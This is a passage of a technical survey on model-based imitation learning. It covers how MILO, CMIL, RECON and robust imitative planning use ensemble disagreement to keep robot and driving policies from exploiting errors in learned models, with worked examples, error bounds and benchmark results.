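MILO's penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset when the reward is known. A policy trained inside a learned dynamics model can exploit the model's errors, as the unpenalised highway policy did. Two methods from 2020 counter this by making the model pessimistic about anything the data do not cover.

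Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's return in the model under the penalised reward r̃ is a lower bound on its real return. λ has to be large because one wrong prediction can affect all later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 1% per step, the required λ is 99 for each unit of error in the predicted distribution.

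*MOReL* (2020) uses a threshold instead. If the ensemble's predictions for a state and action differ by more than the threshold, the simulated episode enters a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward, and stays there. Yu and colleagues point out that a graded penalty, unlike HALT, lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

The practical versions of MOReL and MOPO also measure uncertainty differently. MOReL uses the largest distance between any two ensemble members' predictions, a form of disagreement. MOPO uses the largest variance that any single member predicts, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty. MILO uses MOReL's measure, and Rahul Kidambi worked on both methods.

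Robotics researchers still use this kind of penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained five models on 6 million transitions and penalised their uncertainty with a weight of 1. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced the method on a four-legged robot with several penalty weights. Without the penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. Increasing the weight lowered the reward in the model and brought it closer to the reward the policy earned in a simulator.

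### The MILO algorithm

An imitator has no reward to subtract a penalty from, so MILO constructs a cost from the expert's data as it trains:

1. Train four neural networks on the large dataset, from different random weights, to predict the change in state that follows each action.
2. Define the penalty b(s, a) as the largest distance between any two of the four predictions.
3. Start the policy with one pass of cloning on the large dataset.
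4. Run the policy inside the learned model, and find the cost function f that best separates its states and actions from the expert's.
5. Update the policy to lower f + b in the model and the cloning loss on the expert's pairs. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

The full objective is

min over π, max over f: E_π,model[f(s, a) + b(s, a)] − E_expert[f(s, a)] + λ · E_expert[cloning loss of π]

The first average runs over the policy's own rollouts in the model, and the other two run over the expert's pairs.

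MILO's matching cost f is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, where each feature's weight is the imitator's average minus the expert's. Suppose three features mark whether the car is in the middle of the lane, slightly left, or half a metre off course. The expert spends 90%, 10% and 0% of its time in these positions, and the imitator spends 60%, 10% and 30%. The weights are then −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the policy lowers its cost by spending less time half a metre off course and more in the middle. MILO's actual features are random smooth functions of the state and action. Because a formula gives the best f, MILO avoids the unstable classifier training of other adversarial methods.

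The penalty b discourages the imitator from exploiting the model's errors. Without it, the imitator could match the expert's distribution by swerving, if the model wrongly predicted that a swerve puts the car back in the middle of the lane. The penalty is larger where the four models disagree more. If they predict sideways positions of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.13 metres after a steering command in familiar conditions, the penalty is 0.03. If they predict 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 after a violent swerve, it is 0.7.

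### The error bound

The theory replaces the ensemble with a function σ(s, a) that bounds the model's error. For every state and action, the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state must add up to at most σ(s, a). The penalty is then T times σ, with σ capped at 2. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and n is the number of expert pairs. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the imitator's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

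8T² · E_expert[min(σ(s, a), 1)] + 2T · √(log(2|F|/δ) / 2n)

where F is the set of candidate cost functions, which must include the true one.

The first term depends only on how uncertain the model is along the expert's own path, so the model can be very uncertain elsewhere without loosening the bound. This follows from the same pessimism as in MOPO. The penalty is large enough that a policy's penalised cost in the model is never below its real cost. The imitator also scores at least as well on the objective as the expert's policy would, because the expert's policy is one of the candidates. Only prediction errors and penalties along the expert's own path can worsen that policy's score.

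MILO's bound has no equivalent of DRIL's κ, which a single state can make infinite, but it still requires σ to be valid everywhere. If all the models make the same wrong prediction about a junction and σ is near zero there, the guarantee fails.

The second term comes from having few expert samples. It grows linearly with T, and halving it takes four times as many expert pairs. Chang and colleagues contrast this with the older cloning bound, which grows with T². A later result by Foster and colleagues weakens this contrast for deterministic experts, but MILO's analysis also allows stochastic experts.

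The bound is very loose for realistic horizons. The total cost cannot exceed T, so the first term is informative only if the average σ on the expert's path is below 1/(8T), or 0.00025 for an episode of 500 steps. Chang and colleagues give a formula for σ when the number of states is finite and the model counts transitions. With 100 states, two actions and δ = 0.05, a thousand visits to a state-action pair give a σ of about 0.20, and 100,000 visits give 0.02. Reaching 0.00025 would take about 600 million visits. The bound identifies which data matter, but it does not explain why a million transitions were enough in the experiments.

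### Partial coverage

The first term shrinks as the large dataset grows, provided the dataset covers what the expert does. Chang and colleagues call this condition partial coverage and measure it with the coefficient

C = max over (s, a) of (how often the expert visits (s, a)) / (how often the large dataset contains it)

If a certain steering correction makes up 1% of the expert's steps and 0.01% of the learner drivers' steps, C is at least 100. In a problem with finitely many states and N transitions, the first term is roughly proportional to √(C/N), so a million transitions with C = 100 make it about as small as 10,000 with C = 1. If the expert does something that never appears in the dataset, C is infinite.

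Partial coverage does not require a competent behaviour policy. For example, learner drivers who often put the car in the right position by accident provide the necessary transitions, even if they leave that position a second later. The data also need not include every way a car can go off the road.

With continuous states, C as defined is usually infinite, because the exact steering angle the expert chose may never recur. For models that are linear in some set of features, Chang and colleagues compare how widely the two datasets vary in each direction of the feature space. For example, if the car's response is proportional to the steering angle, recordings at 2 and 5 degrees determine the response at 3.7.

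*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a similar coefficient when the dataset includes rewards. Its error bound shrinks as 1/√N in general, and as 1/N when C is close enough to 1, which means the data come almost entirely from the expert.

Methods that have only expert data need a much stronger condition. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* shows that its lower bound for offline learning no longer applies if the expert's data cover every state that the candidate policies might visit. For example, if a candidate policy might drive a car into a ditch, the data from a careful driver would have to include states where the car is in the ditch.

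### From σ to four neural networks

Nobody can compute a valid σ for a neural network, so MILO uses disagreement instead. Other recent work makes the same substitution. *WOMBET* (2026), which uses a penalised model to generate training data for new tasks, assumes that ensemble uncertainty is at least as large as the true model error. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that the accuracy of the signal depends on the learned ensemble.

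Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well these penalties rank true prediction errors. They trained policies in a model without a penalty, chose the ones that exploited it most, and replayed the steps the model had predicted in the real simulator. The largest pairwise distance, which is MILO's penalty, had a rank correlation with the true error of 0.58 on the simulated robot HalfCheetah and 0.75 on Hopper. On recorded data from unfamiliar policies, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.77. On HalfCheetah, the penalty was therefore less accurate on rollouts that exploit the model, which it is meant to prevent. The ensemble's standard deviation did slightly better in all four tests.

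Lu and colleagues also found that these penalties correlate more strongly with the model's error than with distance from the data, and can be low far from any recorded state. This matters less for MILO than for DRIL, because f already penalises the imitator for leaving the expert's states, and b only has to detect wrong predictions.

However, a ranking does not provide a bound. The practical algorithm also replaces the theoretical weight, T, with one that Chang and colleagues set separately for each robot, from 0.0000001 for Walker2d to 0.0005 for Humanoid. The weights of f and b sum to 1, so f always had a weight of nearly 1. The 5,000-fold range is awkward for an offline method, because a learner without a reward or access to the environment has no obvious way to find the right value.

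### Five simulated robots

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated MuJoCo robots with episodes of 500 steps. Cloning can imitate the expert on these robots from one complete trajectory, so they made the task harder by providing only a few isolated state-action pairs sampled from 100 expert trajectories. They compared MILO with cloning on the expert's pairs, cloning on both datasets together, and ValueDICE, an adversarial method that can reuse old data. MILO scored highest on all five robots and came close to the expert on three. Cloning on both datasets did better than cloning on the expert's pairs alone but didn't match the expert, because it copied good and bad actions alike.

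The amount of expert data limited MILO's performance on the other two robots, Walker2d and Humanoid. MILO matched the expert on both when it received as many expert pairs as one full trajectory contains. It also matched or nearly matched the expert on all five robots when it received one unbroken trajectory.

To test the penalty, Chang and colleagues set b to zero on Hopper and Walker2d. Training became less stable and the final scores were generally lower. The effect on Walker2d is surprising because the penalty's weight there was only one ten-millionth. At that weight, b can influence the policy only if the disagreement is enormous or the differences in f are tiny. The penalty may mainly keep the policy away from rollouts in which the predictions have diverged completely, much as MPUR's penalty did.

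They then replaced the large dataset with data from weaker behaviour policies. The table gives MILO's score as a fraction of the expert's, with the variation across five seeds in brackets.

| Robot | Original behaviour policy's score | MILO with original data | MILO with data from a weaker policy | MILO with data from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25% of expert | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.66 (0.33) | 0.42 (0.36) |
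| Walker2d | 45% | 0.72 (0.02) | 0.27 (0.06) | 0.23 (0.12) |
| HalfCheetah | 66% | 0.96 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.01 (0.02) |
| Ant | 40% | 1.02 (0.02) | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.21 (0.52) |
| Humanoid | 46% | 0.88 (0.10) | 0.72 (0.03) | 0.08 (0.01) |

The weaker policies scored about 12% of the expert on Hopper and about 25% on the other robots. MILO's score on HalfCheetah fell from 0.96 to 0.01, while its score on Ant stayed at 0.99 until the data were random. HalfCheetah's behaviour policy also dropped the most, from 66% of the expert to about 25%, which may explain part of the difference.

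The behaviour policy's score is only a rough guide to how well its data covers the expert's states. Hopper's original policy had the lowest score of the five, yet MILO reached 0.95 with its data. A low-scoring policy may cover those states well if it falls over in many different ways, but not if it barely moves. The bound suggests checking coverage more directly by computing the ensemble's disagreement on the expert's own state-action pairs. This requires no reward or access to the environment, but Chang and colleagues do not report it.

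The collapse on HalfCheetah fits the theory. The penalty b keeps the imitator where the model is reliable, but if the model is unreliable along the expert's path, b pushes the imitator away from the path that f pushes it toward. Lowering the penalty's weight would only let the imitator train on wrong predictions, so fixing this requires more data that covers the missing transitions.

### Learning to return instead of staying close

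Direct comparisons with MILO are rare. *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) contains the most extensive one and argues that penalised methods are too conservative. Its method, SRA, trains a reverse dynamics model to predict which earlier state could have led to a given one. SRA runs this model backwards from the expert's states to generate five-step trajectories that end in those states. The expert's transitions get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, and an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns to reach the expert's states from elsewhere. As training proceeds, SRA also runs the model backwards from other states where the policy has become confident, so the trajectories gradually extend further from the expert's states.

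Shao and colleagues tested nine methods on 14 tasks, with five expert trajectories for each task. In the six maze tasks, the large dataset contained journeys to random goals. In the eight locomotion tasks, it contained data from partly trained policies, and in four of these it also included data from a well-trained policy. The table shows the average score for each group of tasks, on a scale where 100 is the expert's level. CLARE is another model-based method that combines caution about the model with similarity to the expert.

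| Method | Mazes | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning on expert data | 49.0 | 59.2 |
| CLARE | 21.3 | 50.2 |
| MILO | 52.4 | 77.8 |
| SRA's rewards without backward trajectories | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SRA | 140.5 | 86.2 |

MILO was competitive on the robot tasks and had the best score on one Ant task, 115 against SRA's 94. In the mazes it barely improved on behaviour cloning. Plots of the maze show that MILO's policy reaches the goal from states near the expert's trajectories but rarely from elsewhere.

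The disagreement penalty is probably not the main reason. Journeys to random goals cover much of a maze, so the dynamics models should agree over most of it and b should be low. The matching cost f is a more likely cause, because it favours the expert's states and gives little guidance on how to act far from them. Testing MILO without the penalty would settle the question, but Shao and colleagues did not do this. They also did little tuning, and MILO's penalty weight had needed a different value for almost every robot.

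When the HalfCheetah data came only from a partly trained policy, none of the nine methods scored above 44, so changing the algorithm did not make up for missing data there either.

### Other ways to control the model's errors

Some later methods keep MILO's penalty but learn a reusable reward. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) introduced Offline ML-IRL, which searches for the reward under which the expert's demonstrations are most likely. For each candidate reward, it trains a policy in a learned model with a penalty based on ensemble uncertainty. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) also searches for a reward but uses conservative value estimates instead of the penalty. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues that such conservatism is independent of how a method estimates the reward, so a designer could add it to any reward-learning method.

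Offline ML-IRL performed worse than a method without a dynamics model in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The test used random rewards and risk-averse experts, both of which the better method was designed to capture. Offline ML-IRL also needed extra non-expert data, so the result is weak evidence against the penalty itself.

*Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier instead of disagreement. The classifier is trained to separate simulated transitions from real expert ones, and its output is used to weight the simulated transitions in training. The method, DMIL, needs no second dataset. With 2% of the available expert data (20,000 transitions on Hopper), DMIL scored 108.5 on Hopper and 76.9 on HalfCheetah, while cloning scored 53.5 and 23.6. MILO had far fewer expert samples, so these results do not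 show which method is better with a hundred pairs.

*DITTO* (2023) uses no disagreement penalty. It trains the policy inside a world model and rewards it for staying close to the expert's sequence of compact states. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) also uses no such penalty. It compares its method with cloning and four other methods that use imperfect data, but not with MILO.

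Work in offline reinforcement learning has both modified the disagreement penalty and dropped it. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalises the spread in the members' estimates of future reward instead of their predicted states, citing earlier evidence that this predicts real performance better. For example, the models may disagree about a car's exact position in an empty car park when every predicted position is equally good for the driver. This penalty would then be near zero, while MILO's would not. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the penalty but keeps an ensemble, chosen from 128 trained networks.

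## Imitating inside a world model while still collecting data: CMIL and RECON

MILO cannot act in the environment, so it cannot fill the gaps in its dataset. An imitator that can act while it learns can practise in a learned model, try the result in the real environment, and correct the model with what happened. Kolev, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models*, did this for simulated robots that see only camera images. Their method, CMIL, keeps the disagreement penalty from offline learning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, argue that the penalty also keeps the imitator from collecting the data it most needs. Their method, RECON, adds a second policy that seeks out disagreement.

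### Training on imagined steps

CMIL uses the world model of DreamerV2, a reinforcement-learning agent that trains on imagined rollouts. The world model compresses each image into a compact state and predicts the next one. CMIL replaces the single predictor with an ensemble. Training repeats five steps:

1. Run the policy in the real environment and store what happens.
2. Train the world model on the stored steps and the demonstrations.
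3. Starting from stored states, let the policy act inside the world model for a short imagined rollout.
4. Train a discriminator, a classifier that outputs the probability D that a step came from the expert and not from an imagined rollout.
5. Update the policy to increase its reward on the imagined rollouts.

An earlier method, V-MAIL, from *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021), already trained a policy on imagined rollouts with a discriminator. CMIL adds the last term of this reward:

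r(s, a) = log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) − α · std(μ₁(s, a), …, μ_K(s, a))

Here μᵢ is ensemble member i's mean prediction of the next compact state, and α is 10. Before the penalty, a step with D = 0.5 scores 0 and one with D = 0.9 scores 2.2. If the members' predictions for the step with D = 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 and the reward is 2.0. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the penalty is 3 and an equally expert-like step has a reward of −0.8.

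CMIL applies the penalty only to imagined steps. It also trains its estimates of future reward on stored real steps, but without the penalty, because those outcomes came from the environment rather than the model's predictions.

Kolev and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on how far the imitator's total discounted reward can fall short of the expert's. If the unknown reward lies between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is γ, the shortfall is at most

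2/(1 − γ) · (distance between the imitator's imagined steps and the expert's steps) + γ/(1 − γ)² · (average error of the model on the imagined steps)

Both the distance and the error are measured in total variation, so they lie between 0 and 1. The discriminator reduces the first term, and CMIL substitutes disagreement for the second, as MILO does. The bound is loose, like MILO's. With γ = 0.99, an average model error of 0.01 adds 99 to the bound on a shortfall that cannot exceed 100.

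### A robot hand and a kitchen

Kolev and colleagues tested CMIL on two simulated manipulation tasks, with 10 to 20 demonstrations each. In one, a hand with 24 joints rotates two Baoding balls in its palm. In the other, a robot arm opens a microwave, moves a kettle, turns on a light and opens a cabinet over about 250 steps. The baselines were behavioural cloning, V-MAIL and an adversarial method without a world model.

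CMIL came close to the expert's success rate on both tasks within about 250,000 real steps, while earlier methods typically train for around a million. It was the only method to solve the ball task. The baselines also solved the kitchen task, but they learned more slowly and less stably.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the penalty, because CMIL also starts from a cloned policy, keeps a cloning loss during training, and adds noise to the discriminator's inputs. The published experiments don't include CMIL with α set to zero and everything else unchanged. Kolev and colleagues report that the results depend little on the exact values of α and the cloning weight, but that the discriminator noise was essential. With three random seeds per method, the experiments provide reasonable evidence for the full method but little evidence for the effect of the disagreement term alone.

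They also tracked disagreement on the policy's imagined rollouts during training. It fell steadily on both tasks, which they take as a sign that the model was improving. But disagreement would also fall if the policy learned to stay where the ensemble members already agree, which the reward encourages it to do.

### Avoiding uncertainty or reducing it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, penalising uncertainty is usually a bad idea for an agent that can still collect data, because it discourages exploration. Kolev and colleagues argue that imitation is different because the demonstrations already show good behaviour, so the imitator has little need to search for it.

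That argument is weaker when the demonstrations leave more out. *MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) studies an imitator that sees the expert's states but not its actions, as if it had a video of the car without the steering commands. The imitator has to try commands to find out which ones reproduce the video. MobILE therefore turns MILO's disagreement penalty into a bonus, so its policy minimises f − b, the matching cost minus the disagreement. The bonus offsets part of the matching cost in unfamiliar places, so the imitator is penalised less for visiting them, and the bonus shrinks as data accumulate. On five simulated control tasks, MobILE without the bonus learned slowly or never matched the expert.

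Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism of imitators that do see the expert's actions. They distinguish between which predictions a policy can safely use now and which data would improve the model. CMIL's penalty addresses only the first. Because the same cautious policy also collects the data, the model learns little about states just off the expert's path, which the imitator must handle to recover from a mistake.

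Their theory quantifies this with a ratio, κ, of how often the policy visits a state after a disturbance to how often it visits that state normally. The model's average error after a disturbance is at most the largest such ratio times its average error in normal operation. Suppose that after a gust of wind the car spends 20% of its time half a metre off course, compared with 0.1% in normal driving. If the resulting ratio of 200 is the largest for any state, an average error of 0.001 in normal driving allows an average error of up to 0.2 after a gust. If the car is never half a metre off course in normal driving, the ratio is infinite and the theory gives no bound.

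The blind spot is only partial, because a cautious policy still makes mistakes and CMIL stores some early episodes before its main training begins, so the model sees some unfamiliar states. Still, *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) supports the general point. It compared agents in 31 environments and found that those trained on fixed data did worse, largely because they met unfamiliar states at test time. Adding exploration data reduced the problem, and the study recommends including such data in large datasets, which mostly contain expert behaviour.

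### RECON's two policies

RECON trains a main policy and an explorer. They share the world model, the discriminator and the stored data, but have different rewards:

main policy: r = D(s, a) − αU(s, a)

explorer: r = D(s, a) + βU(s, a) · G

U is the disagreement among ten predictors, measured as the standard deviation of their predictions for each number in the compact state, averaged over all the numbers. Both α and β are 10. G, the recoverability score, ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour from where the explorer ends up. The reward uses D itself instead of CMIL's logarithms, and Chen and colleagues made the same change in the version of CMIL they compared against.

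The penalty is small on average. In the trained models, average disagreement ranged from about 0.003 to 0.012 across the tasks, which gives penalties of 0.03 to 0.12, compared with a discriminator score of up to 1.

The explorer and the main policy take turns within each real episode. RECON divides the episode into 15 parts and lets the explorer act for ten steps at a random point in each, which makes 150 steps in a 500-step episode. After each turn, the main policy continues from wherever the explorer left the robot, so the stored data also contain real attempts to recover. Only the main policy runs at deployment. The explorer increases the number of stored parameters by 18% and slows training by about 4%.

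### The recoverability score

RECON computes G entirely inside the world model:

1. The explorer imagines a rollout of 15 steps.
2. From its last state, the main policy takes over for five imagined steps, choosing its most likely action each time.
3. For each of the last three steps, RECON computes σ((D − δ)/0.05). Here δ is a running average of the main policy's usual discriminator score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
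4. G is the largest of the three values, and it applies to every step of the explorer's rollout.

Suppose δ is 0.60 and the explorer leaves the car half a metre off course. As the main policy steers back, its last three scores are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.62. The best score, 0.62, gives G = σ(0.4) = 0.60. If the explorer had put the car in a ditch, the best score might be 0.30, and G would be σ(−6) = 0.002. With a disagreement of 0.02 in both places, the explorer's bonus per step is 0.12 for going off course and 0.0005 for the ditch.

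G depends on what the main policy can do now. A state has a low score if the main policy cannot yet recover from it, even if a skilled driver could, so the explorer should move outwards gradually as the main policy improves.

The explorer's search is circular because it targets states that the model predicts badly, then relies on the same model to predict whether the main policy can recover from them. Chen and colleagues compared these predictions with real rollouts and found that G correlated strongly with whether the policy returned to the expert's path. The correlation was clearly stronger for a policy trained with RECON than with CMIL. In PointMaze, a navigation task, a longer prediction horizon made the predictions more accurate.

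### Results on eight tasks

Chen and colleagues used two locomotion tasks, two mazes and four manipulation tasks, all with images of 64 by 64 pixels. They gave every method the same demonstrations and number of real steps, and used three random seeds. After training, they tested the main policies under conditions absent from training: random noise on the actions, a delay of one or two steps before an action takes effect, and a group of nine other changes, including sudden pushes, heavier bodies and different friction. Each cell in the table gives CMIL's result and then RECON's. The first two rows are total rewards and the others are success rates in per cent.

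| Task | Normal | Noise | Delay | Pushes and altered physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 906 / 909 | 863 / 882 | 409 / 596 | 864 / 916 |
| Walker Run | 421 / 594 | 402 / 573 | 133 / 185 | 379 / 515 |
| Drawer Open | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97 | 95 / 97 | 100 / 93 |
| Faucet Close | 30 / 70 | 15 / 75 | 5 / 85 | 16 / 66 |
| Handle Press | 75 / 70 | 68 / 78 | 80 / 80 | 78 / 86 |
| Hammer | 0 / 2.5 | 8 / 6 | 8 / 26 | 10 / 4 |
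| U-Maze | 40 / 45 | 32 / 38 | 37 / 44 | 33 / 38 |
| PointMaze | 41 / 100 | 42 / 99 | 30 / 100 | 16 / 47 |

RECON did better in 19 of the 24 comparisons with disturbances and worse in four. Since both methods deploy a policy trained with the same reward, the difference should come from the data they collected. In PointMaze, CMIL's policy often drifted into the wall at one turn because it had too little experience of correcting for its momentum there. RECON collected more data than CMIL close to the expert's path and less data far from it.

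Some of these gains reflect RECON's better performance under normal conditions rather than greater robustness. On Walker Run, RECON was already 41% better without a delay, and adding one cut both methods to a little under a third of their normal reward. Hopper Stand is a clearer test of robustness because the two methods earn similar rewards under normal conditions. With a delay, CMIL kept 45% of its normal reward and RECON kept 66%.

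The smaller differences deserve little weight, because RECON's success on Hammer rose from 2.5% to 26% when its actions were delayed, and a delay is unlikely to make hammering easier. Chen and colleagues also list Hammer among the tasks where RECON gained most during training, but neither final policy could complete it reliably under normal conditions.

### Which parts of RECON matter

When Chen and colleagues removed G, the explorer sought disagreement anywhere. They halved β to 5 to keep the size of the bonus comparable. Early learning did not suffer, but later performance fell, most clearly on Walker Run and PointMaze. They also measured how quickly new data reduced disagreement on a fixed set of the main policy's steps. Disagreement fell fastest with RECON. It fell more slowly with the explorer without G than with V-MAIL, which has no disagreement bonus.

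Random exploration improved the model in general but produced too little data near the task. Scoring only how expert-like the explorer's last state looked, without simulating a recovery, also did worse than the full method. How RECON combined the scores of the last few steps made little difference.

Over 15 steps on expert data, the prediction error of RECON's world model was 7% to 38% lower than that of CMIL's in six tasks and practically the same in the other two. But these errors are distances between compact states, and each trained model has its own compact states, so part of the difference could be due to scale. The success rates are better evidence that the extra data helped.

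### Does disagreement track the model's real errors?

CMIL's penalty and RECON's bonus both rely on the predictors disagreeing most where the model is most wrong. Chen and colleagues checked this in PointMaze by sorting held-out data into ten groups by disagreement and measuring the model's error over 15 steps in each group. Near the expert's states, error generally rose with disagreement. Farther away, the relation was weaker, and a group with higher disagreement could have a lower error.

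They attribute this to sparse data and to errors that build up over the rollout. Other experiments suggest that both matter. In the block-pushing model of Khan and Šiljak, the correlation between disagreement and physical error had already fallen to 0.22 by step 15 of a rollout, even in familiar conditions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that disagreement ranked prediction errors well when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, with a correlation of 0.678. With random actions the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. Adding a measure of distance from the training data did not help, and made the ranking worse on new test data.

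The type of world model that CMIL and RECON use may also be prone to drift. *Biased Dreams* linked the gap between disagreement and accumulated error to long imagined rollouts, which tend to drift towards compact states that the model knows well. This could also inflate RECON's recoverability score, since a rollout can drift back to familiar states by itself and look like a successful recovery. The comparison with real rollouts suggests that the score was still useful in the tests, where the recovery lasted only five steps. Khan and Šiljak used a different type of model and did not see this drift. Disagreement in their model kept growing over 50 steps.

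Models that predict physical quantities directly, such as joint angles, seem to have less trouble. Lu and colleagues found that these models' errors came in spikes instead of growing steadily, and that disagreement detected the largest 10% of errors well (an area under the curve of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Longer rollouts with larger penalties often improved the policy. Even with physical states, disagreement may not be the best penalty far from the data. Yu and colleagues found that it worked as well as the models' own predicted variance on standard tasks, but worse on tasks that required unfamiliar behaviour.

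A penalty of fixed weight can therefore be much too small where it matters most. When Khan and Šiljak used unfamiliar action sequences, the physical error after ten steps was 2.6 times its normal level, but disagreement was only 1.2 times its own, so a penalty proportional to disagreement would have risen by only 20%. Raising α would not fix this, because it would increase the penalty on familiar steps by the same factor. Low disagreement far from the data is weak evidence that a prediction is safe, so a method needs other ways to keep the policy close to the data. CMIL and RECON have several, including the discriminator, the cloning loss, and short rollouts that start from real states.

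Exploration can tolerate a less accurate disagreement signal than the main policy can. RECON sends its explorer just beyond the expert's states, where disagreement already tracks error less closely. The explorer wastes some real steps if disagreement there is misleadingly high, but those steps still give the model correct data. When disagreement is misleadingly low, the main policy can learn to depend on a false prediction, and the mistake shows only when the robot acts on it, after which an online imitator can correct its model.

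## Choosing driving plans that every model accepts: robust imitative planning

In the methods covered so far, disagreement mainly shapes the policy during training, and the finished policy acts without an ensemble. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, train several models on the demonstrations in the ordinary way and use their disagreement only during driving, to choose where the car goes next. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), therefore needs no reinforcement learning and no model of how traffic responds.

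### A likelihood for every plan

A plan y is a sequence of future positions s₁, s₂ and so on. An imitative model is a network that takes the car's current observation x, here from a laser scanner, and returns the likelihood that the expert would follow a given plan. It scores one position at a time:

log q(y | x) = Σₜ log N(sₜ; μ(s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, x), Σ(s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, x))

Each term is the height of a bell curve at the planned position, and the curve's centre μ and spread Σ depend on the earlier positions in the plan. This lets the model represent an expert with two good options. If a plan has begun to pass a tree on the left, the curve for the next position is centred further left, so passing on either side can have a high likelihood while driving into the tree has a low one.

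RIP trains each model on its own bootstrap sample, starting from different random weights. Disagreement about a plan is the variance of the plan's log-likelihood across the models. A navigation system supplies the goal, and a separate controller turns the chosen positions into steering, throttle and brake commands. Filos and colleagues assume that the car knows its own position exactly.

### Worst case or average

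The planner repeats four steps while the car drives:

1. Compute the log-likelihood of a candidate plan under every model.
2. Combine these numbers into one score.
3. Add a goal term, which is higher the closer the plan ends to the goal.
4. Adjust the plan by gradient ascent to raise the total, then start to drive the best plan found and plan again from the new observation.

RIP has two rules for step 2. The worst-case rule takes the lowest log-likelihood, and the average rule takes the mean. For comparison, Filos and colleagues tested an optimistic rule that takes the highest.

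Suppose the car has learned only from ordinary junctions and reaches its first roundabout. Plan A goes straight ahead, and plan B slows down and follows the kerb to the right. Both plans end equally close to the goal.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight ahead | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| B: slow, follow the kerb | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

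The average rule picks plan A because two models assign it a high likelihood, while the worst-case rule picks plan B because its likelihood, though not high under any model, is not close to zero under any of them either.

The average rule is also somewhat cautious, because it averages logarithms. If model 3 gave plan A a score of −14, the average for A would fall to −5.3 and the rule would choose plan B instead. Averaging the likelihoods themselves would still favour A by a factor of about 36, because a likelihood close to zero barely changes that average.

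Gradient ascent through every model is slow, so Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 plans, made by clustering the expert's plans. This was 20 times faster and worked as well in familiar scenes, but was of little use in unfamiliar ones.

### Tests on unfamiliar roads

The first test used nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, and measured the distance between the end of each predicted plan and where the car actually ended up. In Boston, a single Deep Imitative Model (DIM) had an average final error of 8.22 metres. RIP reduced this to 7.62 with the average rule and 7.45 with the worst-case rule. The optimistic rule also reduced it, to 7.92, so part of the gain came from having several models rather than from caution. The test scenes were new, but Filos and colleagues could not control how much these scenes differed from the training scenes.

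They therefore built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. Every method learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town, then drove through sharp or oblique turns, a busy town, hills and roundabouts. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction. The baselines included DIM, conditional imitation learning (CIL) and Learning by Cheating (LbC). CIL is a form of cloning that also receives commands such as "turn left". In LbC, a camera-based driver copies a teacher that sees the simulator's true state. The table gives success rates in per cent.

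| Method | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | 66 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| LbC | 0 | 20 | 50 | 8 |
| DIM (one model) | 74 | 47 | 70 | 20 |
| Ensemble, optimistic rule | 69 | 51 | 75 | 6 |
| RIP, average rule | 84 | 65 | 98 | 38 |
| RIP, worst-case rule | 87 | 63 | 88 | 42 |

The optimistic rule is the most informative comparison because it uses an ensemble but isn't cautious. On roundabouts it did worse than a single model, while both RIP rules roughly doubled the single model's success rate. How the planner combines the scores evidently matters more here than the number of models. The differences between the two RIP rules are within the reported standard errors, so neither was clearly better.

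Infraction rates were less consistent. On hills, the average rule's rate per kilometre was 4% of DIM's, and the worst-case rule's was 27%. On abnormal turns, the average rule's rate was 41% higher than DIM's, and the worst-case rule's was 12% lower. Only the ratios are usable, because the published unit, thousandths of an infraction per kilometre, cannot be right. DIM's 50 roundabout drives covered about 12 kilometres in total, so a single infraction would give a rate of about 80 thousandths per kilometre.

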